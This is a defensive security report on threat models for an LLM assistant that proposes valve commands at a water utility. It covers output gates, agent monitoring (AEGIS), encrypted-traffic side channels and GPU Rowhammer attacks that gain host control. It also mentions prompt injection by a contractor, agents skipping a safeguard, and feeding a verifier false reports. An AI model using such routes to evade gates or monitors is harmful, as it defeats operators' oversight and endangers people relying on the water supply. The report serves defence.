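TwinGridShield also hands refused commands back to people, who must be ready to handle them. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. An operator who has not isolated a main without the assistant in two years is a weak fallback when the gate refuses every proposal.

The utility can reasonably let its assistant propose routine valve commands, as long as a gate with its own pressure readings checks them and an operator approves them. The language model should have no part in the gate's decision, the emergency shutdown or the devices that relieve excess pressure, because these must work when the model is wrong. Crews should regularly practise the isolation procedure with the assistant switched off.

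## Side channels, hardware faults and other excluded attacks

The utility's gate can protect the hospital only if nobody alters the gate, tampers with its sensors or closes valve 12 by hand. Every published threat model makes assumptions of this kind. Lee and colleagues excluded six kinds of attack from their simulated nuclear control room: physical access, valid operator credentials, direct use of the control console, changes to the simulator, attacks on hosted model services, and observations of timing or resource use. Other researchers include several of these. Recent attacks have also made it harder to justify excluding side channels and hardware faults.

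### Where threat models draw the line

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system that requires signed evidence for every step between a person's authorisation and the final action. Zheng and Yang assume that the attacker controls the language model completely but cannot forge a digital signature, find two inputs with the same cryptographic fingerprint, alter the checking software or compromise every route to an action. They state that their protocol does not prove these assumptions.

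*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents on supercomputers that many researchers share. Their system, AEGIS, monitors each agent's files, network connections and tools, and can stop an agent that departs from its task. The table compares these two threat models with the control-room study and Dehghantanha's survey.

| Attack | Lee and colleagues | Zheng and Yang | Dehghantanha | Li and colleagues |
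|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of valid credentials | Excluded | Included for one component's key, excluded for a root key | Included, through insiders | Included, because a hijacked agent has its user's permissions |
| Observing traffic or timing | Excluded | Excluded | No matching adversary class | Included |
| Tampering with software around the model | Excluded | Included for ordinary components, excluded for the checker | Included, through suppliers | Included for tools, excluded for the verifier |
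| Compromise of the model's provider | Excluded | Adds nothing, because the model is already hostile | Includes poisoned model files, through suppliers | Excluded |

Some of the differences come from what attackers can do in each setting. A supercomputer runs jobs from different users side by side, so Li and colleagues could hardly exclude an attacker on the same machine. In the nuclear simulation, an attacker at the console could operate the plant directly, and the result would not show how the crew handles hostile messages.

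The exclusions also depend on what the defender can control. A water utility can lock a valve chamber, but it cannot redesign memory chips or change how a model provider sends replies.

A narrow claim is also easier to test. Zheng and Yang call their result "deliberately narrower" than solving prompt injection, claiming only that a model's proposal cannot become an action without complete and valid evidence. None of their 2,560 simulated attacks produced a harmful action. They then removed safeguards one at a time. When one route to an action bypassed the final check, 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and type of work became dangerous again. The tests involved no language model, so they evaluate the design and do not estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

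A plant owner should not simply copy the exclusions in a researcher's threat model. The researcher can leave an attack for someone else to study, but the owner suffers the damage whichever threat model covers the attack.

### Stolen credentials and physical access

A thief who gets the night operator's password and reaches the control-room software can ask the assistant for a valve command and approve the proposal himself. The utility's simple gate checks whether the operator on shift has authority over the valve, and this check would pass. A gate that predicts physical effects would still block a command that cut off the hospital, but the thief could shut a main that nobody had planned to shut, as long as everyone still had a supply.

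The damage a thief can do depends on which credential he has. In Zheng and Yang's design, a thief with one component's key can impersonate that component, but the other checks still apply to whatever he produces with it. A thief with a root key can authorise an entire task, and the later checks will enforce that authorisation. The key that signs missions for the utility's authorisation gate is a root key. The utility should keep it in a device that signs without revealing it, and require a second person's signature for any unusually broad mission.

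Checking behaviour can catch attacks that identity checks miss. AEGIS compares what an agent does with what its task requires, and it detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues built. Rules about permitted behaviour alone achieved 75% detection, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. A similar rule at the utility could flag an account that moves valves unrelated to tonight's repair, whoever has the password. It would not catch someone who stole the password but moved only valves involved in the repair.

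Someone with a key to the valve chamber can close valve 12 by hand, without using any software. The main protection is locks and alarms, which are the responsibility of site security. Tampering with a sensor is harder to notice. If an intruder makes the hospital's pressure gauge read too high, the gate may approve a command it should refuse. A threat model that excludes physical access therefore also assumes that nobody has tampered with the sensors the gate relies on.

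### What encrypted traffic reveals

A side channel is a way to learn about a system from by-products of its operation, such as timing or power use, instead of from its intended output. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone who only watches the encrypted traffic between a user and a language model can often infer the topic of the conversation. An internet provider or someone on the same wireless network could do this.

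Many services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. Encryption hides the text but not its length:

size(encrypted message) = size(original message) + C

where C is a small constant. The observer sees a sequence of sizes and of gaps between messages, and can train a classifier on them.

McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the topic to detect. They wrote 100 versions of the question, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and added 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested the classifiers on versions held out of training. Their score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models and 71.2% for the most resistant one.

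Spying on real traffic is harder because the topic is rare. Suppose there are 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. If the classifier finds a share r of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of its alarms that are correct is

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)

McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision for 17 models at 20% recall, but this projection is based on very few harmless test conversations. For four of those models, projected precision falls to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm in about 2,340 harmless conversations would produce. A classifier with no false alarms in a test of that size could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 0.13%, and its precision at 20% recall could then be as low as 1.5%. The study is strong evidence that traffic reveals the topic, but weak evidence that an observer could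 pick out one conversation in 10,000. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a cautious reading.

They also tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert dummy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending several tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models McDonald and Bar Or tried. After they had collected their data, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined or never replied. The fixes may not be enough, since *NetEcho* (2025) examined the defences in seven common deployments and reported recovering both prompts and replies with an average success rate of 95%.

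Agents may reveal more through their traffic than chatbots do, because their tool calls and multi-step work leave recognisable patterns (*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, 2025). In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents on ten kinds of task, such as coding and contract analysis. A classifier given the whole team's traffic identified the kind of task with about 86% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% or 78.0%, depending on how the team coordinated. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams that coordinated differently from those it was tested on.

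The observer in that study knew the ten possible tasks in advance and had labelled examples of each. Someone spying on the general public would rarely know so much, but a water utility's assistant has only a few jobs, and a former employee could label recorded traffic by matching it to the dates of past repairs. An observer who recognised the traffic pattern of an isolation would know when the crew was about to rely on the hospital's pressure feed, and therefore when to disable it.

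Traffic might also provide some of the feedback that an outside attacker normally lacks. For example, an unusually long exchange could suggest to the contractor that his hidden sentence had changed the assistant's plan. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

The utility has an easier fix than a chat service, because its operators do not need to watch a valve proposal appear word by word. The provider could send each complete proposal in a block of fixed size after a fixed delay. The utility could also run the model on its own premises, which would keep the traffic off outside networks, although an intruder on the utility's network could still observe it.

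### Bit flips in graphics memory

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. If a program reads certain rows very rapidly, charge can leak from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, the kind of processor that runs most language models.

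The attack required the attacker to run a program on the same card as the victim, the card's error correction to be off, and the victim's software to reuse memory that the attacker had just released. The researchers found eight bit flips in four sections of memory on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, after about 30 hours of testing per section. They found none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

A single flip could ruin an image-recognition model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and these models stored each weight in 16 bits:

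w = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

where e is a five-bit exponent and m is a ten-bit fraction. Changing the top bit of e from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut the accuracy of the model ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%, and four other models collapsed in the same way. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were usually enough. Flips in the fraction did almost no harm. The experiment did not include a language model.

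Error correction would have stopped the attack, but it takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning work by 3% to 10%.

A damaged model is the lesser problem for the utility, because a gate built for a hostile model also blocks unsafe commands from a broken one. Two later attacks threaten the computer that may be running the gate.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the tables that record which memory each program on the GPU may use. An ordinary program could then read and change all of the GPU's memory. It used this access to corrupt data belonging to the GPU's driver and gain root access, which is full control of the host computer. The attack worked even when the host had turned on its IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which parts of main memory the GPU can reach. Error correction had to be off, but the researchers found two cloud providers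 that supplied vulnerable types of GPU with it off by default.

GPUBreach also extracted secret keys from a cryptographic library running on the card. This matters for the assumption that nobody can forge a signature, because an attacker who has copied the key can forge one even if the mathematics is sound.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then defeated error correction as well, by finding a way to read the rows beside the target much more often than before. The table compares the three attacks on the A6000. The researchers counted the flips with error correction off.

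| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Error correction during the attack | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Off | Image models stopped working |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Off | Full control of the host |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | On | Full control of the host |

Error correction on these cards can repair one flipped bit in a small block of data and detect two, but three can go undetected. With error correction on, GPUThor caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. Three flips in one block gave the attacker control of the host even with the IOMMU on. Two flips did so only with the IOMMU off, because the card shuts down about 10 milliseconds after it detects the error. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the final stage of the attack took under two minutes.

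A notice from OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, relays NVIDIA's new guidance. It advises owners to keep error correction on but not treat it as complete protection, enable the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and review who shares each card. According to NVIDIA, a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" a takeover of the host. The triple-flip result supports only the claim that it can substantially limit a takeover.

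The attack worked on four workstation cards but failed on the newer cards and other memory types that Lin and colleagues tried. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for the exploit code, and published code greatly reduces the skill an attacker needs. In 2025, the owner of an A6000 could reasonably have excluded memory faults from a threat model because error correction was on, but that reason no longer holds for this card.

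### When an exclusion stops being reasonable

Memory faults most clearly belong back in the threat model when a system shares a graphics card with strangers. A system with its own card can still be vulnerable, because GPUBreach required only running a program of the attacker's choosing. That program could arrive through a compromised plug-in or an assistant that runs code it has written itself.

Side channels deserve attention once the assistant's traffic crosses a network that outsiders can observe. This happens with a hosted model and may happen with a radio connection to a remote pumping station, even if the traffic is strongly encrypted.

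Running the gate on the same computer as the model is the most dangerous arrangement, because an attacker with root access there could change the gate's rules, edit its map of the pipes or send commands around it. Zheng and Yang exclude changes to the checking software, and Li and colleagues exclude an attacker who starts with root access. GPUBreach is relevant to both exclusions because it lets an attacker go from running an ordinary program to having root access. AEGIS keeps its verifier on a central machine but runs a monitor beside each agent, so an attacker with root access to an agent's machine could feed the verifier false reports.

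The utility can avoid most of this by running the gate on a small separate computer with its own connection to the sensors. That computer needs no graphics card and should accept only proposals in a fixed format. An attacker who takes over the model's computer can propose any command, which the untrusted-model assumption already covers.

Induced service faults, such as the failed scans that led agents to skip a safeguard, are a borderline case. A threat model limited to messages excludes them because the attacker sends no text, but an attacker can cause them by using up a shared quota, which requires neither physical access nor a flaw in a memory chip. Hardware attacks can also cause such faults. If the utility's pressure check ran on a vulnerable card, GPUThor could crash it, and Lin and colleagues note that recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes.

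The utility can reasonably decide not to study memory chips, because its fallback for a missing pressure reading has to work whatever the cause.

### How to record an exclusion

A list headed "out of scope" does not tell the next engineer why an attack is there or when to reconsider it. Each entry should state the assumption that justifies the exclusion, name whoever is responsible for keeping it true, and describe what would reopen it. The utility's record might look like this:

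| Excluded attack | Assumption | Responsible | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring tasks from encrypted traffic | Every reply has the same size and delay | Network manager, with the model's provider | The provider turns on streaming, or the assistant starts using a new outside link |
| Memory faults in the graphics card | No outsider's code runs on the card, and the gate is on another computer | Server administrator | The assistant gains a tool that runs code, the card becomes shared, or the card resets without explanation |
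| Theft of the key that signs missions | The key never leaves its signing device | Security engineer | The device goes missing, or a mission appears that nobody remembers signing |
| Tampering with valves or gauges | Chambers are locked and alarmed | Site security | A key is missing, or two gauges disagree |
| Compromise of the model's provider | The gate checks every command, and staff do not rely on the model's summaries for safety | Operations manager | Staff begin to act on summaries without checking the readings |

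The person responsible must be able to notice the event in the last column. For memory errors, a sharp rise in the card's count of corrected errors can be an unreliable signal to reopen the exclusion. According to Lin and colleagues, that count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the card's record of retired memory rows does not include the silent triple flips. New research produces no local warning, so each entry also needs a review date and someone who reads the card maker's security notices.
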